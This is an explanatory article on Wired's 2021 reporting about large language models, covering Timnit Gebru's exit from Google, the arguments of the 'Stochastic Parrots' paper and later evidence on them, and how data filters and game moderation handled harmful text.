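# Wired's AI coverage in 2021: the Gebru cover story and the critiques of large language models

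## What happened at Google, and how was Wired's cover story received?

In 2021 Wired, an American technology magazine, reported repeatedly on large language models, which are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that work with text, and on the argument over who should study their risks. Tom Simonite's cover story, "What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru", went online on 8 June 2021. Gebru, a computer scientist, had led a small Google research group on the social harms of AI with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru left in December 2020 in a dispute over a research paper, and Google fired Mitchell eleven weeks later.

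### Language models and the Ethical AI team

A large language model is trained on large amounts of text to predict words, and can then interpret or generate text. Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher*, explained in Fortune that a model that gets good at guessing the missing word in a sentence also picks up other useful skills, such as summarizing a document or working out which person a pronoun refers to. Earlier software needed separate training for each of these tasks and often did them badly. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion variables and could write long, coherent passages from a short prompt.

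Google's own model, BERT, dates from 2018 and interprets each word by looking at the words on both sides of it. *Understanding searches better than ever before*, Google's 2019 announcement that it was adding BERT to its search engine, gives the example of the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". Google's older software had missed the importance of "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil. Google expected BERT to help with one in ten English-language searches in the United States. In October 2020, it said BERT was used in almost every query in English. Search had just brought in $26.3 billion in a single quarter, according to Vice, so a paper on the risks of large language models concerned technology used in Google's main source of income.

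Gebru and Mitchell co-led the twelve-person Ethical AI team. Gebru was known for a 2018 study with the researcher Joy Buolamwini, which showed that facial recognition software misidentified people of color, especially women, far more often than white men. Her job at Google was to look for such problems in AI systems, including Google's own. She had also co-founded Black in AI, a group that supports Black researchers in the field.

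### The paper and Gebru's exit

In the autumn of 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and three members of their team wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, and one of Bender's students. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" reviewed existing research on the costs and biases of large language models. Like every outside publication by Google staff, it had to pass publication review, the company's internal check of research papers before release. Vice reports that the paper was submitted on 7 October and approved the next day.

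The objection came about six weeks later. Gebru described it in an email to an internal group for women at Google Brain, the AI division where she worked, and Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed the full text. At a meeting called with two and a half hours' notice, her manager's manager told her to retract the paper by 27 November. She asked who had objected and what she could change. Eventually she learned that her manager could read her the feedback from a "privileged and confidential document", but that she could not know who had written it. She wrote that she sent back a detailed response and only received the same order again.

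According to NPR (2020), Google had offered the alternative of taking all its employees' names off the paper. Gebru replied that she would remove her name if the company told her who had taken part in the review and exactly what they had said. Otherwise, she would talk to her manager about "a last date". Separately, she sent the email to the women's group, telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nothing came of them.

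Megan Kacholia, a vice-president above Gebru, replied for Google on 2 December 2020, and Gebru posted parts of the message on Twitter that evening. According to NDTV, Kacholia wrote that Google could not meet Gebru's demands and respected her decision to leave, and that parts of her email to the group were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". The next morning Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave staff the company's version. He said the authors had shared the paper one day before its deadline, when Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for reviewers. He said the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored too much relevant research. He also said that Gebru had told Google she would leave unless it met her conditions, and that Google had accepted her resignation.

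Gebru says that Google fired her and censored her work. Both sides accept that she set conditions, that Google refused them and that she had raised the subject of leaving, but they disagree over whether she resigned. She had not named a date. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* reported that she had asked to negotiate one after her vacation, and that Google cut off her email account before she got back. Gebru's direct manager, Samy Bengio, knew of no resignation, according to Vice. Kacholia's complaint about the email to the women's group is a reason to dismiss someone and has little place in a letter accepting a resignation. On these facts, "fired" describes the event better than "resigned".

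Vice also wrote that California law treats a worker as fired if they offer to leave on a later date and the employer ends the job at once. That rule fits Gebru's case only loosely, because she and Google had not yet agreed on a departure date.

Gebru's own explanation went beyond the paper. "My theory is that they had wanted me out for a while," she said in NPR's *Ousted Black Google Researcher*, because she spoke up about issues affecting Black people and women. An open letter calling her dismissal "unprecedented research censorship" had more than 200 signatures from Google employees by the evening of 3 December, and about as many from outside. By 4 December MIT Technology Review counted more than 1,400 employees and 1,900 others. Most of the employees who signed did so within a week. Kahn reported more than 2,200 of them among over 5,300 signatories on 9 December, and by 20 January 2021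 there were 2,700 among nearly 6,000.

### Was this how Google normally reviewed papers?

Dean defended Google's actions by citing the paper's lateness and quality. The paper was submitted with one day's notice, which matches the dates in Vice's report, but such lateness was ordinary. Gebru's former colleagues published a letter on 7 December with data on past reviews, and reported that most approvals came right before a deadline and that 41 percent came after it. Those figures do not show how often Google withdrew a paper after approving it, which is the more unusual step here. The missed two-week rule also does not explain why managers demanded a retraction a month and a half after the approval.

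Dean wrote that Google's internal review aimed to rival the rigor of peer-reviewed journals. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, disputed this on Twitter, writing that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". Eight current and former employees likewise told the news agency Reuters that standard review looked for pitfalls such as the disclosure of trade secrets. Dean told staff that reviewers often asked for changes and judged some papers unsuitable, and that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her co-authors. The conference's own reviewers accepted the paper, which appeared in the proceedings in March 2021.

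Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters investigation from 23 December, disclosed another kind of review. Since about June, Google had asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up any of dozens of subjects, including the oil industry, China, religion and bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, the company had asked authors not to show its technology in a bad light. When researchers wrote a paper on recommendation software, the kind that picks the next video on YouTube, a manager told them to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Their draft had contained "concerns" about disinformation and political polarization, but in the published version they wrote that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness.

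Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper went through this process, so its reporting does not prove why Google stopped the paper, but it does show that Google was editing research for tone in the same months. The most concrete example came from Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher who co-wrote a paper showing that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. In an email to hundreds of colleagues on 8 February 2021, he wrote that company lawyers had required changing "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and removing references to Google technology. He called the edits "deeply insidious". Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the tone and said they had corrected legal terms that the researchers had used inaccurately. That could explain why the lawyers also struck out "breach", but it is harder to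 see what legal error there was in "concerns".

*Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), another Reuters report, published by BusinessLive, includes both the email and Google's answer. It is based on a recording of a staff meeting on 19 February. There Dean conceded that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing". Managers promised new procedures by the end of June, with a questionnaire to assess each project's risk and no extra vetting for most papers. But Dean stood by his criticism of Gebru's paper. He told staff that Google wanted research on the environmental impact of technology, but not research that cited data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" and left out better figures. Gebru defended the citation. Whoever was right about the number, the authors could have addressed the objection in a revision, and Gebru had asked what she could revise.

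### Mitchell's firing and the reorganization

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff on 9 December that he would look into how Gebru had left. A week later her old team asked him in a letter to reinstate her. They also wanted Kacholia out of their reporting line, writing, "We have lost trust in her as a leader" (quoted in Fortune, 2020).

Mitchell had stayed on as head of the team and criticized the company in public. On 19 January 2021 Google locked her out of its network, and the lockout lasted a month. Kahn (2021), in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*, reported the company's explanation that its systems had detected an account that had "exfiltrated thousands of files" and shared them with several external accounts.

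Meanwhile, Google announced on 18 February that Marian Croak, a vice-president with a long record in internet telephony and one of its few Black executives, would lead a new center for responsible AI. Moghadam (2021), in *Marian Croak’s vision for responsible AI at Google*, presented the center as Croak's creation. The center brought together ten teams. Croak would report to Dean, as Grant and Bass (2021) noted, which left the ethics researchers under the executive who had defended Gebru's removal. One member of the Ethical AI team complained that they were "the last to know about a massive reorganisation", according to Silicon Republic's *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research*.

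The next day, 19 February, Google fired Mitchell. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader*, the company cited several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reports that Mitchell said she had used automated software to search emails for examples of Google discriminating against Gebru. On Twitter she wrote that she had acted "to raise concerns about race and gender inequity" and to speak up about Gebru's firing.

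Both accounts can be true. Someone collecting evidence of discrimination from company email will probably also copy confidential material and other people's data, and a company can enforce a genuine security rule against an employee it would be glad to lose. Google did not say which documents Mitchell had taken, so outsiders cannot judge how far her search went beyond its stated purpose. Mitchell's union, the Alphabet Workers Union, said when Google locked her out that it feared retaliation.

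Google finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit on the day it fired Mitchell but did not disclose the findings, Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) reported. It did announce that executives' pay would depend partly on diversity goals and that it would introduce new procedures for "sensitive" departures. Dean apologized in a memo obtained by Axios (*Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry*, 2021), writing, "I understand we could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity." He did not withdraw the claim that Gebru had resigned. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) dates the new review process to after "a prominent researcher left".

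### The cover story and its readers

In a story published less than four months after Mitchell's firing, Simonite asked whether Big Tech can take criticism from within. The description of the story here comes from pages other than Wired's own, mainly *Stochastic parrots*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log that quoted the story at length.

In those passages Simonite made the paper seem much less dramatic. The authors had run no new experiments, and Mitchell had expected readers to find the result boring. An academic who saw it after submission called it "middle of the road". The authors had not hidden it, either. Gebru told Dean about the draft in October, after he had praised her in her annual review, and he replied that it was not his area but that he "would definitely learn from reading it". This is evidence against the idea that the paper surprised management, though Dean could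 have known about the draft without having read it.

Simonite did not find out who had decided to stop the paper, or why. Dean's email to staff said he and Kacholia "ultimately made" the decision, so the unknowns were presumably who had raised concerns about the paper and what the confidential document contained. Google explained the secrecy to Wired by saying that managers had feared Gebru would spread their feedback around the company.

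Language Log's writer was most interested in how unnecessary the affair had been. The writer considered the paper so "bland and uncontroversial" that publishing it could hardly have hurt Google, and called suppressing it "at best an own goal" and at worst a sign of serious internal problems. The writer also cautioned that Simonite's material seemed to come mainly from Gebru's and Mitchell's side.

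Some of the blog's readers pressed that last point. One, who signed as Seth, argued that the paper was only the last episode in a long quarrel over how people at Google could disagree about such subjects. He thought reviewers had good reason to fear being publicly accused of racism or drawn into a lawsuit, and that Wired had shown too little sympathy for that fear. Another, AG, replied that if so many people had sound technical objections, they could publish them. A third commenter, who had spent his career in corporate research, wrote that senior managers look after business processes and don't judge facts, so once someone high in a product division opposes a paper, its merits hardly matter. All three were guessing about Google, but the third account does explain how a mild paper could meet such a harsh response without anyone having planned it.

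Gebru also objected to part of the story, in tweets that Seth quoted. The passage, apparently written by Simonite, suggested that her demeanor could make people avoid technical topics for fear of arguments about race and gender.

The people closest to the affair were pessimistic about Simonite's larger question. Bender expected "a chilling effect" on ethics research inside companies, where many of the field's experts worked because the money was there. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told Vice that companies "can spike any research they want". She suggested more public and philanthropic funding, and unions for researchers. Zoubin Ghahramani, the research director whom Dean had asked to clarify the review rules, took the opposite view at the February meeting, eleven days after Carlini's email. He said of research critical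 of Google, "We need to be comfortable with that discomfort."

### After Google

Neither Gebru nor Mitchell returned to Google. MIT Technology Review listed Gebru as an independent scholar in a 2021 speaker biography. On 2 December 2021, a year to the day after her exit, she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute, a foundation-funded organization for AI research outside the large technology companies. In 2024 she and the philosopher Émile Torres published a long critique of the ideas behind the pursuit of human-level AI. Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models and datasets, in 2021 and became its chief ethics scientist. In 2025 she and three colleagues there argued that developers should not make fully autonomous AI agents.

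## What did the "Stochastic Parrots" paper argue, and how have its claims held up?

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, drew on earlier research to question the growing size of language models. In 2019, Google's BERT had 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. By early 2021, Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes of training text. Bender and colleagues asked what expense and harm this growth caused, who bore them, and whether it was leading toward machines that understand language. They discussed energy use and financial costs first, then training data and misdirected research, and finally the harm that fluent text can do when nobody is accountable for it.

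### Energy and the disputed carbon figure

"Stochastic Parrots" based its argument about environmental harm mainly on a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and two colleagues. Strubell's team estimated that one "neural architecture search", in which a program tries out thousands of candidate designs for a model and keeps the best, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year.

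Bender and colleagues also noted that most language technology serves people already well off, while climate change reaches the most marginalized communities first. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives to suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi, the language of the islands.

Dean's complaint about the carbon figure was justified. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, including Dean, recalculated it in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (April 2021), four months after Gebru's exit. The search had run at Google, so they could look up what had happened.

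Strubell's team calculated about 626,000 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2e (carbon dioxide equivalent) by multiplying four numbers: 8 chips, 979 million training steps, 0.00028 hours per step, and 0.2855 pounds of CO2e per chip-hour. Google's researchers had searched with a smaller model, not the full-size models Strubell's team assumed, and with an eighth as much text per step. They therefore needed only one chip, and each step took 0.00012 hours. Correcting the number of chips and the time per step reduces the total to 15.2 tonnes, 18.7 times less. Google's chips also did 3.3 times as much work per watt as Strubell's team had assumed, and its data center used less energy on overhead such as cooling. Including these differences lowers the figure to 3.2 tonnes, 88 times below the original estimate.

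Outsiders could hardly have worked all of this out. Patterson and colleagues admitted that the details were scattered across Google's original paper. A follow-up, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), listed the Parrots paper among those that had repeated the estimate and called the repetition understandable. But Bender and colleagues had added some confusion by writing that "the training procedure" emitted the 284 tonnes. That estimate was for the search, which happens once, while training the model it found emits about 2.4 kilograms.

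The correction applies to a single search. In the same 2021 study, Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes, almost twice the disputed figure and about as much as three round trips by a passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. Another of their results is a stronger objection to the claim in "Stochastic Parrots" that environmental impact grows with model size. Google's Switch Transformer has more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it took about a seventh of the energy to train because it uses only a tiny share of its parameters at any moment.

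Google's researchers partly answered the fairness objection with a translation model that covered 100 languages and improved most on those with little training text, such as Yoruba. Training it emitted the equivalent of 4.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The model benefits people whom "Stochastic Parrots" described as left out, but it doesn't resolve who bears the environmental harm from all the other models.

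Training also uses less energy than inference, the running of a finished model. Bender and colleagues had warned that inference might use far more in the long run, and Patterson and colleagues cited an estimate by the chipmaker NVIDIA that inference made up 80 to 90 percent of the computing work.

In 2022 Patterson and colleagues forecast that total emissions from training would level off and then shrink within the decade if the whole field adopted efficient models, chips and data centers and chose places with clean electricity. Machine learning had stayed below 15 percent of Google's energy use for three years. The industry has grown enormously since then. Epoch AI (2026), in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, put the computing equipment at the largest operating site at 946 megawatts. At full load, that equipment would use as much electricity in under an hour and a half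 as GPT-3's entire training did.

More exact figures for current models are hard to give because their makers publish so little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI companies on what they disclose, found that ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave none of the key information on environmental impact. Google's own researchers had urged everyone in 2021 to publish energy and emissions figures. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), by Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, including Strubell, blamed this lack of disclosure for a good deal of misinformation, since people who want a number fall back on rough estimates and repeat them out of context.

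Some governments have tried persuasion. *How can AI accelerate the green transition?* (2026) describes a voluntary coalition that France and two United Nations agencies launched in February 2025. The coalition offers tools for measuring the footprint of AI systems. Gebru's view has hardened. On a podcast that Duran introduced in November in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), Gebru argued that AI data centers are not really necessary.

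### Training data that outsiders cannot inspect

Bender and colleagues argued that even a very large sample of the web does not represent people fairly, because every stage of collecting it favors those who already dominate online. GPT-2, for example, was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 survey found that 67 percent of American Reddit users were men and 64 percent were under 30. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a filter to select web pages resembling GPT-2's data, so Reddit users' tastes influenced that model's training data too. OpenAI also added Wikipedia, where surveys found that women and girls made up at most 15 percent of editors. Harassment drives some people off large sites, and crude word filters can remove writing by minorities along with pornography.

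Models then reproduce what is in their training data. One study cited in "Stochastic Parrots" found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Another found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites in GPT-2's training data. Testing a finished model catches only some of these problems. Automatic toxicity scorers tend to rate sentences as more toxic when they merely mention a marginalized group, and testers look only for the prejudices they have thought of. Social views also change after training ends. Because retraining is expensive, a model may keep using older, less inclusive language, a problem "Stochastic Parrots" calls "value-lock".

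"Stochastic Parrots" warned of "documentation debt," which arises when a dataset is undocumented and has become too large to document afterwards. It recommended that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as they can document within that budget.

The leading companies have not shown that they do this. Training data was the most opaque area in the 2025 transparency index, as in 2023 and 2024. The index measures disclosure, so some companies may keep good records in private. Either way, outsiders can find biased answers by testing a model, but they cannot trace those answers to a source or check what a filter removed. *Stop saying LLM* (2025) comes close to the 2021 complaint when it proposes that regulators ask whose positions a model reproduces, whose it suppresses, and how anyone could audit this.

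Keeping datasets small enough to document would have meant giving up any benefits of larger ones. Bender and colleagues thought this acceptable partly because they doubted that more data would ever lead to understanding.

### Do high scores show understanding?

BERT had set records on tests designed to measure language understanding, and researchers were working hard to beat such tests and write new ones. Bender and her colleagues thought much of this effort was misdirected, because "no actual language understanding is taking place". They gave an empirical reason and a theoretical one, and the two have held up very differently.

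The empirical reason was that models exploited spurious cues. If a word happens to appear more often in a test's right answers than in its wrong ones, a model can score well by favoring that word without understanding the question. Researchers had removed such cues from the test data and shown how much BERT-style models depended on them.

This was a fair criticism of the tests of the time, but it cannot explain what the strongest models do now. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Because the problems were unsolved, there was no answer key with telltale words for the model to exploit. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45 percent of the papers came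 with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that works on such proofs.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports a more direct test. The experimenters wrote tasks resembling small invented languages, in which a model had to go against familiar word patterns to follow an instruction's meaning. Across three families of rules, the models' responses shifted in the direction expected if they were following the meaning. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and for most rules most models did. Even "base" models, which have had only the initial training in predicting text, showed the effect. Familiar patterns still strongly influenced the results, and the experimenters did not claim that the models understand as people do.

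That pull may help explain why models are less reliable than their best scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The top five got 96 to 98 percent right on one attempt, but their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right on repeated attempts and on close variants of the same question. A person who understood a question would rarely miss a near-copy of it, so the drop gives some support to the older suspicion that models rely on surface cues. But 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misperceiving images, which has little to do with the argument about language in "Stochastic Parrots."

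Bender still holds her position. In a footnote to an encyclopedia article, Bender (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) wrote that people infer a model's "capabilities" from finite sets of test questions, and that such claims have no support without a theory of how the system produces its answers. On her view, what testers call reasoning may be a model repeatedly producing likely next words. The warning is sensible for tests whose questions or answers might have been in the training data, but much less convincing for new mathematics. A proof can be correct even if no one can explain how the model found it, and describing the output as "likely next words" doesn't explain why the proof works.

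### Form and meaning

The theoretical reason came from a 2020 paper by Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller. On their account, a language pairs forms, such as sounds or written characters, with meanings, which depend on what a speaker intends to communicate. A language model trains on text, which is only form, so it never receives the meanings, however much text it processes. In lecture slides on the same paper, Bender compares this with how babies learn a language. They need interaction, and hearing the language on television or radio is not enough.

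Bender and Koller illustrated the point with an imaginary octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people. It learns to predict their messages well enough to pass for one of them in small talk. But when a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful reply because it knows nothing about bears or sticks.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the octopus argument alongside two older ones. In the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling the characters and produces fluent answers without understanding them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Eventually, some of the symbols have to connect to something outside the language, such as perception or interaction with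 other people.

Bender, Gebru and their co-authors argued that when people read a text, they imagine whoever wrote it and what that person meant, even if no person wrote it. Generated text therefore gets its meaning from its readers. The model has only joined sequences of words by probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

The artist Eryk Salvaggio (2026) went line by line through the passage in which Bender and colleagues wrote that generated text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. He largely accepted the point about intention. He had most trouble with the one about readers, because companies adjust their models using people's ratings of the answers, so an imagined reader does shape the text. He also saw an easy reply to the paper's statement that the training data never included sharing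 thoughts with a listener, since much of the web consists of people doing that. In the paper's defense, he answered that the data preserve what people wrote but not what they intended.

Other critics deny that text is form alone. *Stop saying LLM* cites Piantadosi and Hill (2022), who hold that a word's meaning lies in its conceptual role, or roughly how its concept relates to others. If they are right, a model could learn a good deal of meaning from text, because text is full of such relations. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) treats language simply as the totality of texts, and it objects that linguists judge models by requirements taken from their own theories. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) observes that children use language skillfully long before they can make the explicit judgments that linguists ask for. In his view, calling models stochastic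 parrots is "an insult to people's intelligence".

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026), a philosophical critique, objects more narrowly that the comparison with parrots underestimates models that write out their intermediate steps, because these models gain information from their own words and parrots do not. It concedes that such models still have no firm tie to the truth.

Bender has since clarified the metaphor. In an October 2024 interview (Bender, Costello and colleagues 2025, *Unsafe AI for Education*), she responded to the common objection that models produce new sentences. She said that "stochastic" already allows for this, because the model repeats things according to probabilities and not word for word. She also said that the verb "to parrot" was a better source for the image than the bird, which surely has an inner life. Both points are reasonable. She further remarked that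 a model's output is true or useful only "by chance". If she meant luck, that is not reasonable, because luck does not produce long proofs that pass a computer check. She may have meant that the model does not aim at truth, which is a different claim and harder to test.

Better performance alone will not refute the argument about meaning. Searle's story already includes fluent answers, so anyone who accepts his conclusion has no reason to abandon it when a model's answers improve. Mathematics is an especially poor test, because a computer can check a formal proof without knowing what any of it means. The two sides disagree about how to define meaning, which one side says requires intention and contact with the world and the other says requires only the right relations among concepts.

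But an argument that no performance can refute also can't be used to predict what models will fail to do. Bender and Koller did predict that their octopus would be helpless when faced with a new problem, and models now regularly solve new problems. People can still believe that models lack meaning in Bender's sense, as long as they don't use that belief to predict what models can't do.

### Text that nobody answers for

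The paper's warnings about harm depend much less on philosophy. Readers assume that someone is accountable for a fluent sentence, but with generated text there may be no such person. Bender and colleagues gave the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned the "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent and gave no sign of the mistake. They also cited a study in which GPT-3 wrote in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, and warned that extremist groups could fill a message board with such text to make a recruit feel surrounded by like-minded people. They added that biased text would reinforce readers' prejudices and then enter the training data of later models.

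In 2020 this was partly speculation. Most language models were parts of larger systems, for example picking the most likely wording in an automatic transcript, and Bender recalled in the *Unsafe AI for Education* interview that the authors had felt on "thin ice" when they wrote about generated text. Within a few years, companies were encouraging people to use chatbots for information. This was the paper's best forecast, and it holds whether or not models understand anything, because a patient who gets bad advice from a very capable model still needs to know who is responsible.

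The parrot image may even have weakened the warning. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* points out that people may see less need to regulate a system they think of as a parrot. Salvaggio respects the 2021 paper, but he wrote in Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks* that he was "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for AI agents, in which several models work together. He prefers to call those "stochastic flocks".

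"Stochastic Parrots" mostly recommended planning to address these risks. Before building a model, developers should weigh its energy and financial costs and talk to the people it might hurt, including those who will never use it. A team could hold a "pre-mortem", in which its members imagine that the project has failed and work backwards to the causes. The paper also called for researchers to spend less time chasing higher test scores and more time finding out how models reach their answers.

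Bender and colleagues saw that their advice could disadvantage people they hoped to protect. Better language models had improved speech recognition, and with it the automatic captions that many deaf people use. The researchers doubted that captioning needed the largest models, which were too slow for live speech. If it did, they suggested keeping the models for that purpose, regulating their other uses, and adding a hidden watermark to generated text so that software could detect it.

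## What else did Wired report about large language models in 2021?

Wired ran at least five other stories about large language models in 2021. Tom Simonite wrote about a list of obscene words that Google used to clean training data, and about sexual content in a text game that ran on GPT-3. Other stories covered attempts to make language models less racist, a test of GPT-3's ability to write disinformation, and a dispute over Stanford's term "foundation model".

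Four of the five stories concern harmful text or efforts to prevent it, but that is weak evidence of what Wired emphasized, because researchers and other outlets singled these stories out, which probably favors controversy. Measuring Wired's emphasis would require counting everything it published on AI that year. Bender's list of press coverage can't replace that count because it is selective. It includes Simonite's word-list story of 4 February 2021 but leaves out his cover story, which was about her paper.

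Other outlets also covered these subjects. Fortune's *Your favorite A.I. language tool is toxic* (Vanian, 2020) covered racist and sexist output nine months before Wired's June story on the problem. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) covered the disinformation test on the day the researchers released it.

### A list of bad words

To train its T5 model in 2019, Google took a copy of a large part of the web and cleaned it with simple rules, described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Google removed any page that had fewer than five sentences, a curly bracket (a sign of computer code), or even one word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". The stock-photo company Shutterstock first compiled the list to stop its search box from suggesting obscene terms, according to Autostraddle's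 *How AI Erases Queer Content*. Google's rule ignored how a page used a listed word, though a word that is unwelcome in a search suggestion can be ordinary in an article.

Two months after Simonite's story, Dodge, Sap and colleagues, including Margaret Mitchell, measured the word list's effects in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). They compared Google's dataset with a version filtered by every rule except the word list. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. That was 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the text, probably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. The researchers then sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics.

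Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The list includes "sex", which could explain why Dodge and colleagues found pages about same-sex marriage and dating among those discarded. They read a sample of 50 discarded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. So most of the sample was text that Google meant to remove. But a model trained on few ordinary pages about gay people will probably handle such writing badly in tasks such as translation and search.

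*Can We Make Text-Based AI Less Racist, Please?* (2021), a summary of Wired's June story, reports that Dodge studied the removal of any text containing the words "gay" or "lesbian". The paper instead describes a less deliberate process, which removed a page if any listed word appeared anywhere on it.

The differences between dialects were larger. The list removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those in white-aligned English. The researchers identified the dialects with a program trained on 60 million tweets. The program may have treated some of the listed words as signs of a dialect, which would exaggerate the gap.

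Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using such lists on web data, and some have used other methods. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes blocking 4.6 million web domains and scoring other web addresses by the words in them, so one rude word in a page's text no longer excludes it. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examined 16 newer filters, many of which use a small model to predict how toxic a page is or how closely it resembles writing already considered good. But the developer of a Dutch model still dropped every document with a listed word, as *Fietje* (2024) reports, and the list included "zak", which can be an insult but usually means "bag".

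The newer filters may also remove queer writing, though now because they rate its slang as low quality. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, tested a model trained on data that had passed through both toxicity and quality filters. How well the model predicted a slang term had no significant relation to the toxicity scores of sentences containing it, but the model did worse on terms whose sentences had low quality scores. This correlation doesn't prove that the filter caused the poor predictions. Researchers were still auditing training-data filters in June 2026, when *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* appeared.

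### Filtering a game

The games company Latitude had similar trouble when it filtered what people wrote and read in AI Dungeon, a game that used GPT-3 to continue whatever story a player typed. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, Simonite reported in Wired that a new monitoring system had detected players typing words that led the game to produce sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. "This is not the future for AI that any of us want," said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

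Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reported that players were "up in arms" after Latitude added a word filter in April 2021. Even the phrase "eight-year-old laptop" could trigger it. Latitude later apologized in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, explaining that OpenAI had given it little time to build its own filter. The alternative was OpenAI's filter, which also barred the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude's software banned some players by mistake, and its staff read private stories to check whether they had been flagged correctly.

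Many of those players had not written the offending text. The model had produced it unprompted, which filtering the players' words could not prevent. Community members found unsafe material in the stories Latitude had used to train its version of the model. Latitude removed the material and retrained the model, but the game still produced such content, and the company said OpenAI's underlying model had also been trained on unsafe data. Latitude had an interest in sharing the blame, but it also admitted that it should have screened its own data.

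In August 2021 Latitude stopped reading private stories and began using its own models for requests that triggered OpenAI's filter. It later changed its main AI supplier. AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?* describes the company's current approach, which limits the model's output. The software generates several continuations and shows the player one that passes a narrow filter against the sexual exploitation of children. Players face no penalty when the model reaches that limit, and nobody reads their unpublished stories.

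A similar dispute has since arisen over images. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, over sexualized pictures of real people who had not consented.

### Retraining GPT-3 with 80 answers

Khari Johnson's June story, which the education blog Curmudgucation (2021) recommended, covered OpenAI's attempt to change how GPT-3 behaved, along with several other attempts. It also described a test by Abubakar Abid, who heads a company that makes tools for testing AI. Abid filled the blank in "Two ___ walk into a" with the names of different religious groups and had GPT-3 complete each phrase ten times. Nine of the ten completions about Muslims mentioned violence, compared with two for Christians and one each for Jews, Buddhists and Sikhs.

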